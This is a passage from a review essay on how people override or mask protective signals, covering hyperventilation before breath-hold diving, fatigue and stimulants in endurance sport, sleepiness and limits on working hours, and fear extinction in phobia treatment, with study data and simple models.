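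Elite divers come very close to losing consciousness. Physiologists express the amount of oxygen in the blood as a pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and in the arteries of a resting person it is a little under 100. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* (Elia, Gennser and colleagues, 2024) gives about 27 mmHg as the theoretical limit of consciousness, but notes that researchers have measured about 20 in divers at the end of a hold. *Breath-Hold Diving* (Patrician, Dujić and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit nearer 20. It cites a diver who reached 23 mmHg after a 435-second hold and did not faint, and a study of exhaled air in which divers lost motor control at an average of 20.3 mmHg, but not at 23.0.

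No single level of oxygen saturation marks the point of blackout for every diver. In *Hypoxic blackout in dynamic apnea*, Mulder, Löfquist and colleagues (2026) recorded oxygen saturation in trained freedivers who swam 75 and then 100 metres underwater. One blacked out at the end of the longer swim with a saturation of 51%, while divers in earlier studies had stayed conscious at 25 to 44%.

### Breathing off the carbon dioxide

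Hyperventilating before a dive delays the urge to breathe considerably but delays blackout only slightly. A few seconds of deep, fast breathing removes carbon dioxide from the lungs and blood but adds little oxygen, because a healthy person's haemoglobin is already almost fully loaded.

Pernett, Bergenhed and colleagues measured the effect in 18 volunteers with little or no freediving experience (*Effects of hyperventilation on oxygenation, apnea breaking points, diving response*, 2023). Each volunteer lay on their stomach with their face in cold water and held their breath five times for as long as possible, with two minutes between holds. They did this once after normal breathing and once with 15 seconds of hyperventilation before every hold. The researchers varied which series came first.

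| Average over the five holds | Normal breathing | Hyperventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at the start | 29.0 mmHg | 17.4 mmHg |
| First involuntary breathing movement | 89 s | 112 s |
| Length of hold | 111 s | 133 s |
| Carbon dioxide at the end | 40.3 mmHg | 38.5 mmHg |
| Oxygen at the end | 89.4 mmHg | 83.4 mmHg |
| Lowest oxygen saturation | 93.6% | 90.6% |

The gas pressures were measured in air exhaled by 13 of the volunteers, and the times of the first breathing movement are from the seven who made such movements in every hold. At equal durations, oxygen saturation was about 96% in both series, so hyperventilation seems to have lowered oxygen mainly by making people hold their breath longer.

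The risk grew with repetition, though the averages look mild. In the hyperventilation series, the lowest saturation fell from 94.0% in the first hold to 86.7% in the fifth, and four people ended the fifth at 75% or less. Saturation did not fall this way in the normal series. Recreational divers usually make many dives with short rests, which may be why so many of them black out.

In *The physiology of survival*, first author Andrew Baker describes a similar incident on a family holiday. His son had swum about 25 metres underwater several times without trouble. Before one last attempt, his son hyperventilated a little, and Baker later found him lifeless at the bottom of the pool. His father and sister resuscitated him, and he recovered fully.

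Elia and colleagues ran a harsher version of the experiment with nine non-divers, who made three maximal holds after normal breathing and three after 30 seconds of hyperventilation. The researchers stopped any hold in which oxygen saturation fell to about 65%, which happened in eight of the 27 holds after hyperventilation and one of the 27 after normal breathing. Everyone had fasted overnight, which slows carbon dioxide production, so people who have eaten might stop in time somewhat more often.

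### Blackout before the urge

A simple calculation shows how the order of events can reverse. Patrician and colleagues model a dive with rates from an elite diver holding still, whose carbon dioxide rose by 0.0688 mmHg a second while oxygen fell by 0.212. Suppose the urge to breathe comes at a carbon dioxide pressure of 50 mmHg, which is an assumption, and blackout at an oxygen pressure of 27. If the diver starts with carbon dioxide at $C_0$ and oxygen at $O_0$, the times in seconds are

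$$t_{\text{urge}} = \frac{50 - C_0}{0.0688} \qquad t_{\text{blackout}} = \frac{O_0 - 27}{0.212}$$

For normal breathing, we set $C_0 = 40$ and $O_0 = 97$. For hyperventilation, we set $C_0 = 21$, the lowest pre-dive value for elite divers in *Toward a hyperventilation detection system in freediving* (Pernett, Mulder and colleagues, 2025). $O_0$ can then be 112, since hyperventilation raised oxygen by about 15 mmHg in the 2023 experiment.

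| | Normal breathing | After hyperventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Urge to breathe | 2 min 25 s | 7 min 2 s |
| Blackout | 5 min 30 s | 6 min 41 s |

After normal breathing, the diver feels the urge to breathe three minutes before she would lose consciousness. After hyperventilation, she loses consciousness 21 seconds before the urge would have come. Each mmHg of carbon dioxide she breathes off delays the urge by about 15 seconds, but each extra mmHg of oxygen delays blackout by only about 5 seconds.

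The result depends on the assumed threshold. If the urge came at 45 mmHg, it would still precede blackout after hyperventilation, but by 52 seconds instead of more than four minutes. The calculation also leaves out the chemoreceptors' response to low oxygen, which may give a real diver some late warning. Baker and colleagues caution that the time between that warning and unconsciousness can be very short, especially for swimmers, whose muscles use oxygen quickly.

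Depth adds another danger. At 10 metres the surrounding pressure is double that at the surface, which also doubles the pressure of the oxygen in a diver's lungs. If that oxygen pressure has fallen to 50 mmHg by the time she turns back, she has enough to stay conscious at that depth, but at the surface the same oxygen would exert only 25 mmHg. As she rises, oxygen can pass from her blood back into her lungs, and she may black out within the last few metres.

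### How many divers die

Australia recorded 175 deaths related to breath-hold diving from 2001 to 2013, and investigators linked 22 of them to blackout from lack of oxygen. The Divers Alert Network (DAN), a diving safety organisation, collected reports of 726 deaths worldwide from 2004 to 2017, mostly of recreational snorkellers, but did not say how many had blacked out. Pernett and colleagues cite both totals in their 2023 paper and are sure that these figures understate the problem. DAN's report on 2010 to 2013 lists blackout, "likely facilitated by excessive hyperventilation", among the most common causes of incidents, according to DeeperBlue's *DAN Issues Latest Dive Incident Report*.

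*Snorkelling and Breath-Hold Diving Fatalities in Australia* (Lippmann, 2025) extends the Australian record to cover 2000 through 2021. Of the 317 people who died, up to 34 drowned after running out of oxygen during a long breath-hold. Eight of the 34 were practising in pools, six of them with other people nearby who weren't watching closely. Many of the 317 were older snorkellers with heart disease, so the total is a poor measure of the danger of breath-holding.

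Many of these deaths had no witnesses, so investigators may have to guess whether the diver blacked out before drowning. The records also do not include how many dives people made, so researchers cannot use them to calculate the risk per dive or the extra risk from hyperventilation.

### What divers put in its place

Lifesaving organisations mostly try to preserve the urge to breathe as a stopping signal. Baker and colleagues, several of whom work for British water-safety bodies, tell swimmers not to hyperventilate and coaches to follow the rule "Never ignore a strong urge to breathe." They recommend that every open-water breath-hold diver have a partner who does nothing but watch. Since 2014, New York City has required pools to post warnings about hyperventilation and prolonged breath-holding.

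Competitive freedivers can't follow the rule about the urge to breathe, because their sport consists largely of ignoring that urge. They rely on other people instead. In the study by Mulder and colleagues, a safety diver accompanied each swim. When one participant blacked out, the safety diver used a routine called "blow-tap-talk", and the participant was conscious again within five seconds. Downey counts only two deaths in many decades of regulated competition, though other divers have died in training.

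Divers also learn to watch for signs of low oxygen. Expert divers told researchers that they do mental arithmetic during very long holds, or check that they can still see in colour. Competitors have another reason to watch for these signs, because a blackout means disqualification. Federations have also stopped recognising some records. In "no limits" diving, people ride a weighted sled down and an inflatable device back up. One international federation had largely stopped validating these records by 1970, and another suspended them in 2012 after several divers died.

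Warnings against hyperventilation work less well when divers don't know they are hyperventilating. In a 2025 study, Pernett and colleagues told 21 trained freedivers at two national competitions to breathe normally before three timed holds. Average carbon dioxide before each hold was between 29 and 31 mmHg, below the usual range of roughly 35 to 45. The divers were breathing at a normal or slow rate, but too deeply. The untrained volunteers tested in 2023 also started their "normal" holds at 29 mmHg, so waiting for a breath-hold, or breathing through a laboratory mouthpiece, may lower anyone's carbon dioxide.

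The 2025 team built a chest strap that estimates how much a diver is breathing. Its readings explained 27 to 42% of the variation in carbon dioxide, which is promising for a prototype but too little for a dependable alarm. In the 2023 paper, Pernett and colleagues suggested a monitor that would alert divers when their oxygen saturation was falling from dive to dive. Such a monitor would measure the danger much more directly than the urge to breathe does.

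The Ama, women who dive for seafood in Japan and Korea, do not need such a device. They can make more than 100 dives in a session, do not hyperventilate, and rarely report blackouts. In one study, their carbon dioxide before a dive was a normal 42 mmHg. Short dives are safer and also let them recover quickly and keep working, so their planning and the signal lead to the same choice.

### Overruling and silencing

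A diver who resists the urge to breathe still knows when it began and can feel it getting stronger. Suppressing the urge by hyperventilating removes that information, and the diver may mistake the lack of an urge for safety. In the experiment by Elia and colleagues, the same people tried equally hard in both conditions, yet reached the safety cut-off eight times as often after hyperventilation.

*Fatal and Nonfatal Drowning Outcomes Related to Dangerous Underwater Breath-Holding Behaviors* (Boyd, Levy and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in New York State. It describes 16 healthy swimmers who drowned or nearly drowned after deliberate breath-holding between 1988 and 2011. Five had hyperventilated, and four of those died. The other 11 all survived. However, two of the deaths happened in a single incident, and all five who hyperventilated were advanced swimmers who may have pushed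 themselves harder.

Resisting the urge to breathe also kills people. Lippmann writes that Australian divers now report hyperventilation less often, having largely replaced it with training to tolerate high carbon dioxide and low oxygen, but that blackouts persist. An earlier study of expert freedivers, which Pernett and colleagues cite in 2023, found no extra blackout risk from hyperventilating before a motionless hold, and experts may be better at sensing low oxygen itself. The evidence supports the narrow conclusion that, mainly for people without that skill, delaying the urge to breathe by hyperventilating is more dangerous than resisting it.

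Hyperventilation meets most of the conditions for a case supporting the argument about planners. People learned that it quiets the urge to breathe and used it to stay down longer, though the danger remained. Almost all of them presumably wanted to live, which is the goal the urge serves, but that goal only gave divers a reason to bring a partner if they knew how the urge worked, and it did not protect the others. Knowledge has led divers both to override the urge more and to take more precautions. Freedivers now go far deeper than physiologists once thought possible, with someone waiting to pull them out.

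Unconsciousness ends any voluntary breath-hold, regardless of the diver's willpower or technique. A person who faints on land starts breathing again and usually regains consciousness, but a submerged diver's first breath may fill her lungs with water.

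## Fatigue: endurance sport, stimulants and limits on working hours

When a cyclist ignores her tiredness, her legs hurt, the pace gets harder to hold, and eventually she slows down. She does not usually black out without warning, as a diver can. Physiologists disagree about whether fatigue is a breakdown, in which her muscles can no longer do the work, or a signal that stops her while they still can. If it is a signal, motivation or drugs may be able to postpone it.

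### Muscle, governor or effort

*Task Failure in Endurance Sports* (Pérez-Díaz, Salas-Montoro and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing explanations for task failure, the moment when an athlete can no longer hold the intensity she needs, although she still intends to. It separates the measurable loss of force from the feelings that make someone less willing to continue, because either can end a ride.

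The oldest explanation of fatigue is that the muscles themselves fail. Muscles run on a molecule called ATP, which they can rebuild quickly from a small store of phosphocreatine. Hard exercise drains that store and leaves behind phosphate, which makes muscle fibres respond less to the calcium that triggers contraction. Acid also builds up, and potassium leaks out of the fibres, so nerve impulses spread through them less easily. In longer events the muscles also run low on glycogen, their stored carbohydrate.

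A variant of this account adds feedback from the muscles to the brain. Amann and colleagues had people cycle to exhaustion at 80% of their peak power, then used magnetic pulses to make their thigh muscles twitch. The force of the twitch had fallen to what looked like a critical level. Amann proposed that nerve fibres in the muscle carry signals about its chemical state, and that the nervous system reduces its own signals to the muscle before the loss of force goes too far. Thomas and colleagues later argued against a fixed threshold, because people tolerate a greater loss of force when exercising a small group of muscles than a large one.

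In 2001 Tim Noakes and colleagues proposed that the brain contains a "central governor" that monitors the body during exercise and limits how hard the muscles can work. On this theory, the symptoms of fatigue are a stopping signal that the brain uses to prevent damage, for instance to a heart that is running short of blood.

Inzlicht and Marcora (2016) argue in *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* that the model fails because people override the governor so easily. People exercise for longer when they use motivational self-talk, and even when smiling faces flash on a screen too briefly for them to notice, though early versions of the model held that nobody could consciously override the governor. Inzlicht and Marcora expect a real safety system to be as hard to override as sweating at a job interview, which nobody can stop at will. Later versions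 allowed for motivation, but also for almost everything else, so it is hard to say what result would count against them.

This objection is weaker than Samuele Marcora and Inzlicht suggest, and Marcora has a rival theory to defend. A safety system could produce fatigue well before the body is in danger and still let small incentives push people somewhat further. People can also override hunger and the urge to breathe when they have a reason to, yet both still protect them most of the time.

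Marcora's own view is that people stop when a task demands more effort than they are willing to give. Suppose felt effort starts at $E_0$ and rises by $k$ every minute, and let $M$ be the most effort a rider will put in. She then stops after

$$t = \frac{M - E_0}{k}$$

minutes. A prize might raise $M$, while anything that makes effort climb faster shortens the ride. Effort in this sense is different from pain. Inzlicht and Marcora suggest that it reflects activity in the brain areas that command the muscles, and that signals from the heart, lungs and legs do not directly determine it. If they are right, the proxy is the strength of the brain's own commands, which is some distance from the dangers of overheating or heart damage.

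### A sprint after exhaustion

If muscle failure causes exhaustion, an exhausted rider should be unable to produce more power than the task requires. *The limit to exercise tolerance in humans* (Marcora and Staiano, 2010) tested this with ten fit men. The men first sprinted on a stationary bicycle and averaged 1,075 watts. Each then rode at a constant power, 242 watts on average, until he could not go on, which took about ten and a half minutes. Immediately afterwards they sprinted again and produced 731 watts.

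Their muscles had clearly tired, since sprint power had dropped by about a third, but it was still three times the power they had just failed to hold. Men who perceived more effort during the ride also tended to stop sooner, with a correlation of −0.82 between perceived effort and how long they lasted. That fits Marcora's theory but doesn't rule out others, because failing muscles would both make a ride feel harder and end it sooner.

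Critics objected to the pedalling speeds. According to Allen and Westerblad (2010), in *What limits exercise during high-intensity aerobic exercise?*, the men pedalled at 137 revolutions per minute in their first sprint, but their long ride ended when they could no longer stay above 60. The power a muscle can produce depends on how fast it shortens, so a fast sprint is poor evidence of what the same legs could do at a slow cadence.

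Ferguson, Wylde and colleagues (2015), in *No reserve in isokinetic cycling power at intolerance during ramp incremental exercise*, used a bicycle that could switch instantly to a fixed pedalling rate of 80 turns a minute. Twelve endurance-trained men rode while the required power rose by 20 to 25 watts a minute. When a rider could no longer pedal faster than 55 turns a minute, the bicycle switched to the fixed rate and he made five pedal strokes as hard as he could. The men averaged 391 watts in those strokes, compared with the 352 watts the task required. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that no reserve remained.

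Their title is more definite than their data justify. Individual riders ranged from 4% below the required power to 35% above it, and twelve people is a small sample for detecting an average difference of 11%. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory, on people aged 29 to 72, found a small but significant reserve of 18%. Even so, these figures are much smaller than the threefold gap reported in 2010.

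Staiano, Bosio and colleagues (2018), including Marcora, answered the objection in *The cardinal exercise stopper*. Eleven volunteers rode to exhaustion and then sprinted, pedalling at 60 turns a minute in both. The ride had required 269 watts, and they could still produce 469 in the sprint. The more recent *Imposed expiratory resistance, dynamic hyperinflation and locomotor power and fatigue* found a reserve both in rides at constant power and in rides where the power kept rising.

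| Experiment | Type of ride | Power left above the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marcora and Staiano | Constant power, pedalling speeds not matched | 202% |
| *Imposed expiratory resistance* | Constant power, normal breathing | 109% |
| *The cardinal exercise stopper* | Constant power, same pedalling speed | 74% |
| *Imposed expiratory resistance* | Rising power | 52% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Rising power, trained men | 11%, not significant |

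The type of ride seems to explain part of the disagreement. When the required power keeps rising, it ends up closer to the most the rider can produce, so the rider finishes with less power in reserve than after a constant ride at a lower power.

Riders can hold this reserve power for only about three to five seconds, which does not show that an exhausted cyclist could have ridden for another minute. *Imposed expiratory resistance* offers an interpretation that does not require riders to decide to give up. It proposes that, at the limit, their muscles can still briefly produce more power than their oxygen supply can sustain.

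Pain, at least, does not seem to be what stops people. In a second experiment, Staiano and colleagues had twelve people endure a painfully cold stimulus until they could bear no more. The participants rated its unpleasantness at 9.7 on average. They then used that experience as the reference for rating their pain during a ride to exhaustion, and those ratings reached only 5.0.

### Where the dispute stands

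Pérez-Díaz and colleagues conclude that none of the existing models explains task failure, and that the relative importance of its causes changes with intensity. Physiologists call the boundary between sustainable and quickly exhausting exercise "critical power". When people cycle above it, they consistently fail with the same high acidity, high lactate and low phosphocreatine in their muscles. This is good evidence that the muscle contributes to failure in hard efforts. Below critical power the pattern differs, and the brain's reduced drive to the muscles probably matters more.

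Even above critical power, though, directing people's attention or giving them motivational cues has lengthened their rides in some experiments. Iannetta and colleagues also found that people rated their effort at or near the maximum when they stopped, at every intensity tested. Marcora would expect this, but it does not show whether effort causes people to stop or only accompanies stopping.

The evidence for one of Marcora's better-known predictions is weak. If effort sets the limit, people should find cycling harder and stop sooner after a long, tiring mental task. An influential experiment found this, but Holgado and colleagues failed to replicate it. According to a later analysis, the studies were too small and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. After correction for this bias, the effect was negligible. The mental tasks may have bored people more than they tired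 them, so the failure is stronger evidence against the standard test of the theory than against the theory itself.

Brain recordings have not settled the matter. Pérez-Díaz and colleagues know of no published recording of brain activity at the moment of task failure, because movement and sweat spoil the electrical signal and people must lie almost still in a scanner.

For a comparison with trained limits, exactly where fatigue arises in the body matters less than whether it comes before harm, as it usually seems to. Cordeiro, Rabelo and colleagues (2017), in *Physical exercise-induced fatigue*, distinguish fatigue, which ends exercise before any damage, from exhaustion, in which a person may pass the body's limits. Experimenters make the same distinction in rats by checking whether the animal has stopped keeping up with the treadmill, which indicates fatigue, or cannot turn itself over when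 placed on its back, which indicates exhaustion.

### Stimulants in the heat

Riders slow down in hot weather, which limits how much heat their muscles produce. Several experiments have given them drugs that weaken this restraint.

In *Acute dopamine/noradrenaline reuptake inhibition enhances human exercise performance*, Watson, Hasegawa and colleagues (2005) gave nine trained men either a placebo or two 300 mg doses of bupropion, an antidepressant that slows the removal of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers in the brain. The men cycled for an hour at 55% of their maximum power, then rode a time trial, completing a fixed amount of work as fast as possible. They did this at 18°C and at 30°C.

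Riders on the placebo finished the time trial in 30.6 minutes at 18°C and 39.8 minutes at 30°C. Bupropion made no difference at 18°C. At 30°C it cut their time to 36.4 minutes, so they recovered more than a third of the time they had lost to the heat. They finished with an average core temperature of 40.0°C, against 39.7°C on the placebo, and with faster heart rates. They reported the same effort and discomfort from the heat as on the placebo.

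Roelands, Hasegawa and colleagues (2008) then tried methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, which acts mainly on dopamine. *The effects of acute dopamine reuptake inhibition on performance* reports that eight trained male cyclists took 20 mg one hour before the same kind of ride. Again the drug had no measurable effect at 18°C. At 30°C the time trial took 38.1 minutes instead of 45.4, and core temperature rose above 40°C. The cyclists' ratings of effort and heat stress did not change, and Roelands and colleagues warned that such drugs might increase the risk of heat illness.

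Since the work $W$ in a time trial is fixed, average power is $W/t$, and the gain from a drug is

$$\frac{P_{\text{drug}}}{P_{\text{placebo}}} = \frac{t_{\text{placebo}}}{t_{\text{drug}}}$$

Judging from the average times, riders produced roughly 9% more power on bupropion and 19% more on methylphenidate. They seem to have paced themselves by how they felt, as people normally do, but on the drugs each level of feeling went with a higher power and a hotter body. If the drugs had only made them keener, they should have reported more effort. A rider on methylphenidate may think she is respecting her limit, unlike a diver who holds out against the urge to breathe.

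The evidence for the gains in speed is weak. The two results in the heat have p-values of 0.046 and 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and either might have missed it with a couple of different riders. *ADHD Prescription Medications and Their Effect on Athletic Performance* (Berezanskaya, Cade and colleagues, 2022) covers three other bupropion trials. In one, nine women did 7.5% more work in the heat (p = 0.042). The other two found no significant improvement. In one of those, the cyclists had taken the drug for ten days, so perhaps their brains had adapted to it.

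The statistical evidence for the rise in core temperature is stronger, but the rise has more than one possible cause. The riders were already warmer at rest when they had taken methylphenidate, so harder pedalling cannot fully explain it. Cordeiro and colleagues nonetheless judged better performance in the heat to be the only clear and reproducible effect that drugs altering dopamine or serotonin, another messenger linked to fatigue, have in people. They favour the idea that dopamine blocks a stop signal from a brain area that regulates temperature. In rats, caffeine raised dopamine in that area, and the rats ran for longer and got hotter.

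### Cooler core, hotter muscles

Amphetamine may also delay fatigue in a different way, by helping the body lose heat. *Amphetamine enhances endurance by increasing heat dissipation* (Morozova, Yoo and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which six rats ran on a treadmill that got faster and steeper every three minutes. Each rat ran once after an injection of amphetamine and once after an injection of salt water. With 2 mg of amphetamine per kilogram of body weight, the rats lasted 17.3 minutes, compared with 14.8 after salt water. In another six rats, half that dose had no measurable effect on core temperature or oxygen use.

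The rats stopped at practically the same core temperature with amphetamine (40.0°C) as without it (39.9°C), so the drug had not simply let them put up with more heat. They warmed up more slowly with the drug, although they used as much oxygen at each workload as without it.

To work out why, Morozova and colleagues used a model with two compartments, the core at temperature $T_c$ and the muscles at $T_m$, in a room at $T_a$:

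$$\frac{dT_c}{dt} = P_c - \eta\,(T_c - T_m) - \eta_a\,(T_c - T_a)$$

$$\frac{dT_m}{dt} = P_m - \eta\,(T_m - T_c)$$

$P_c$ and $P_m$ are the heat that each compartment produces, $\eta$ sets how fast heat passes between them, and $\eta_a$ sets how fast the core loses heat to the room. Fitting the model to the measured temperatures gave an $\eta_a$ of 0.0156 per minute after salt water and 0.0194 after amphetamine. In a room at 24°C, a rat with a core at 39°C would therefore lose about 0.23°C a minute to the room after salt water and 0.29°C after amphetamine.

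In the model, muscles can lose heat only through the core. The rats on amphetamine ran longer and reached higher workloads, so in the model their muscles ended up hotter than those of the other rats, although their cores were equally warm. Overheated muscle can break down and release substances that disturb the heart and damage the kidneys. If a rat stops partly because its core is hot, the drug cools the core, where that signal arises, while the danger grows in the muscles. However, nobody measured the muscle temperatures, so these estimates depend on the model being right.

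The cyclists finished with higher core temperatures on the drug than on the placebo, so faster heat loss cannot be the main explanation for their results. Amphetamine seems able to have the same effect, since Morozova and colleagues cite earlier work in which rats on amphetamine reached a higher core temperature before giving up in hot surroundings.

### Dopamine and noradrenaline apart

Bupropion acts on both dopamine and noradrenaline, so experiments with it cannot show which of them postpones fatigue. *Distinct Roles of Dopamine and Noradrenaline in Physical Fatigue* (Arenales Arauz, Mali and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nine men and nine women. Each person took methylphenidate, a placebo and reboxetine, which slows the removal of noradrenaline, on separate days. Each time, they then repeatedly straightened their legs against a weight until they could not complete the movement.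 Neither they nor the researchers knew which they had taken that day.

People managed about 174 repetitions on the placebo and 176 on methylphenidate, a difference too small to be meaningful. They managed 149 on reboxetine, which was 13.2% fewer than on the placebo after adjustment for practice and sex. Cyclists in an earlier experiment also did worse on reboxetine, in both cool and hot rooms, so dopamine is the more likely source of the gains with bupropion.

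Methylphenidate's failure to help here fits the cycling results at 18°C. Lifting a weight with the thighs strains a small group of muscles and barely heats the body. If the muscles themselves set the limit in such a task, a drug that changes how effort feels has little to work on. (Methylphenidate has sometimes helped in ordinary temperatures as well. Arenales Arauz and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which people lasted longer under greater physical strain without reporting more effort, and two that found no benefit.)

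Ratings of fatigue and effort during the task were similar on all three treatments, but the researchers compared them at the same fraction of each person's task, such as halfway to failure. People reached halfway earlier on reboxetine, so their effort must have climbed faster with each repetition. On every treatment they stopped at an effort of about 9.6 or 9.7 out of 10, much as Marcora's formula predicts for a larger $k$ and an unchanged $M$. This reading is simpler than that of Arenales Arauz and colleagues, who took the similar ratings as evidence of a split between what people felt on reboxetine and what they could do.

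People felt less sleepy on methylphenidate than on the placebo, and afterwards they rated their own performance more highly, although they had done no better.

### Who plans around fatigue

An athlete who deliberately takes a stimulant fits the argument about planners better than the volunteers in these experiments, because researchers chose the volunteers' drugs and hid them. The athlete has learned what dulls her fatigue and uses it to keep going, although the heat is as dangerous as before. The death of the cyclist Tom Simpson in 1967 is a familiar warning about stimulants in endurance sport.

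These drugs only partly override fatigue. Riders who took them still tired and paced themselves, though in Watson's experiment they did so at a body temperature a few tenths of a degree higher than without the drug. In none of the human trials did the warning signal disappear, as a diver's urge to breathe can after hyperventilating.

Anti-doping rules also help protect the fatigue signal. According to Berezanskaya and colleagues, the World Anti-Doping Agency bans amphetamine and methylphenidate, though most sports allow them for athletes with a documented diagnosis. In 2021 the agency monitored bupropion but did not ban it, despite evidence that it can raise performance and core temperature in the heat. An athlete could therefore defeat the purpose of the ban without breaking it by taking bupropion. The ban also protects fair competition as well as health, so it is weak evidence that athletes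 would choose to preserve the fatigue signal for its own sake.

### Sleepiness and the clock

How sleepy people feel can be a poor guide to how impaired they are, even when they have taken no drug. Van Dongen and colleagues reported in 2003 that when people slept short nights for two weeks, their impairment kept growing but their ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off. Someone in that state may feel no more tired than yesterday and yet be less fit to drive.

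A driver who drinks coffee to stay awake knows that she is drowsy. After two weeks of short nights, she may have no warning to override, because her sleepiness no longer increases as fast as the danger. Wanting to get home alive doesn't help her much either, since she relies on feeling sleepy to judge when she is at risk.

Regulators have therefore limited the hours that drivers and pilots may work, much as climbers may fix a turnaround time before they set out. Unlike a rule to stop when tired, a limit on hours still applies when people have got used to fatigue or masked it with coffee. Inspectors can also check a record of hours, whereas they cannot check how sleepy a driver felt. The limit also takes the decision away from the driver, who wants to get home, and the employer, who wants the delivery made.

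Limits on working hours preserve a signal to stop by replacing fatigue with a rule, but they are weaker evidence of how an individual planner treats her own limits, because regulators impose them on people who might prefer to keep working. A driver who wants to continue can still plan around the limit, for example by falsifying her record of hours.

Hours on duty are also only a proxy for fitness to drive. A driver who slept well and feels fine must stop when he reaches the limit, while one starting her shift after a night up with a sick child is allowed to drive.

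## Fear: exposure, climbing and turnaround rules

Fear can stop people before they start, whereas fatigue builds up as they work. A rat that expects a shock freezes, moving only to breathe. People at a height may stiffen too. *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* reports an experiment in which 42 people stood on unstable ground while a headset showed them an open lift platform rising up to 40 metres above a city. Those with a strong fear of heights made faster, smaller balance corrections, a rigid way of standing that the researchers consider maladaptive. So although fear keeps people away from edges, it may make them less steady when they stand at one.

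Fear weakens when people repeatedly face what they are afraid of without being harmed. Therapists use this to treat phobias. Mountaineers may go through much the same process in places where the danger is real. Before they set out, many of them agree on a time to turn back.

### How fear fades and returns

In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly play a tone to a rodent and follow it with a shock, until the tone alone makes the animal freeze. In the second stage, which psychologists call extinction, the researchers play the tone many times without the shock, and the animal gradually stops freezing.

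One classic theory, the Rescorla–Wagner model, treats extinction as unlearning. Let $V$ be the strength of the link between tone and shock. In a simple version of the model, each trial changes $V$ to

$$V + \alpha\,(\lambda - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\lambda$ is 1 if a shock follows the tone and 0 if none does. Suppose $V$ starts at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Ten tones without a shock then bring $V$ down to $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. The link has almost gone, and only another pairing of tone and shock can restore it.

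*The computational nature of memory modification* lists three ways in which an animal's extinguished fear can come back without any new pairing of tone and shock. It may return simply because time has passed (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the fear (renewal). The psychologist Mark Bouton, whose work did much to establish this, argued that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first when the animal hears the tone again.

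Renewal matters for therapy. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* gives the example of a patient who faces spiders until his fear diminishes. If he became afraid in his cellar and lost the fear in a clinic, it may return when he next goes into the cellar.

The old memory may not always survive. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* says that most research suggests extinction is new learning, but that some data suggest erasure in certain cases. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before a modified form of extinction training. Their month-old fear did not return by any of the three routes. The groups contained only nine or ten mice, though, and the fear could have persisted without appearing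 in the three tests. In most cases, exposure seems to suppress a fear but leave much of it intact.

### Two hours in a virtual office block

A person who seeks treatment for a phobia is planning to weaken one of her own stopping signals. The treatment can work quickly. *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality for treatment of fear* (Freeman, Haselton and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of a program that needs no therapist. The researchers used local radio advertisements in Oxfordshire to recruit 100 adults, who had been afraid of heights for an average of 30 years. They randomly assigned 49 to the program and 51 to usual care, which in practice meant no treatment.

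The program took place in the atrium of a virtual ten-storey office building. A virtual coach, voiced by an actor, first asked participants what they thought would happen to them at a height and how sure they were. Participants then tested their predictions on one floor after another, where a safety barrier slowly dropped away, or they had to rescue a cat from a tree or play a xylophone near the edge. The coach also asked them to give up habits such as closing their eyes or holding on to something, because people who rely on such habits never find out that they would have been safe without them. Freeman and colleagues wanted participants to form "memories of safety" that would counteract the fear, which fits Bouton's account of extinction.

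Participants spent an average of about two hours in the headset, spread over two weeks. The main measure was a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80, with higher scores meaning greater fear. The treated group's average fell from 52.5 to 28.1 by the end of treatment and was 27.5 two weeks later. The untreated group started at 54.2 and finished at 52.6. After adjustment, the final difference was 24.3 points (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 27.9), about twice the standard deviation of scores at the start. Fear fell by at least half in 38 of the 49 treated people and in nobody in the untreated group.

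These are very large effects, but Freeman and colleagues did not take anyone to a real height, and two weeks is a short time to look for spontaneous recovery. The company that owns the program also helped fund and design the trial. In an earlier trial of 33 people that Freeman and colleagues cite, virtual and real heights worked equally well with a therapist present, and the improvement was still there six months later. The coach in Freeman and colleagues' own trial also encouraged people to visit real heights between sessions, which may make renewal less likely because they learn that they are safe in more than one place.

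Someone who loses their fear of a balcony with a sturdy railing has corrected a false alarm, so the trial does not show planners getting past a limit that protects them. But exposure would presumably weaken a justified fear too, as long as nothing went wrong during practice.

### A woman with almost no fear

A few people lack most fear of outside threats because of brain damage. The best known is a woman whom researchers call S.M. According to Medical News Today, a rare genetic condition called Urbach–Wiethe disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain in late childhood. Yandell reports in *Scaring Those Who Have No Fear* that people with such damage may feel no fright at spiders, horror films or even life-threatening trauma. They may also be unable to learn new fears. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* mentions a patient who could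 not learn to respond to a cue that came before something unpleasant.

The breathing experiment mentioned earlier in connection with diving involved three such patients, S.M. and two other women. Each took one deep breath of gas containing carbon dioxide. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that the women gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the feeling as panic and said it was new to them.

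John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected the opposite, because he had found in 2009 that the mouse amygdala can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear. The women's panic must have come from somewhere else in the brain. This fits an older hypothesis, which *Chronic immobilization stress occludes in vivo cortical activation in an animal model* summarises, that people have a separate alarm for suffocation.

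Three patients are enough to show that people can panic without an amygdala, but not how the alarms work together in a healthy brain. Patients with amygdala damage seem to panic more readily than other people when they inhale carbon dioxide, so an intact amygdala may normally restrain the suffocation alarm. Still, a person can lose one alarm almost completely and keep another, and training herself out of one fear does not necessarily weaken the rest.

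### Why climbers use a clock

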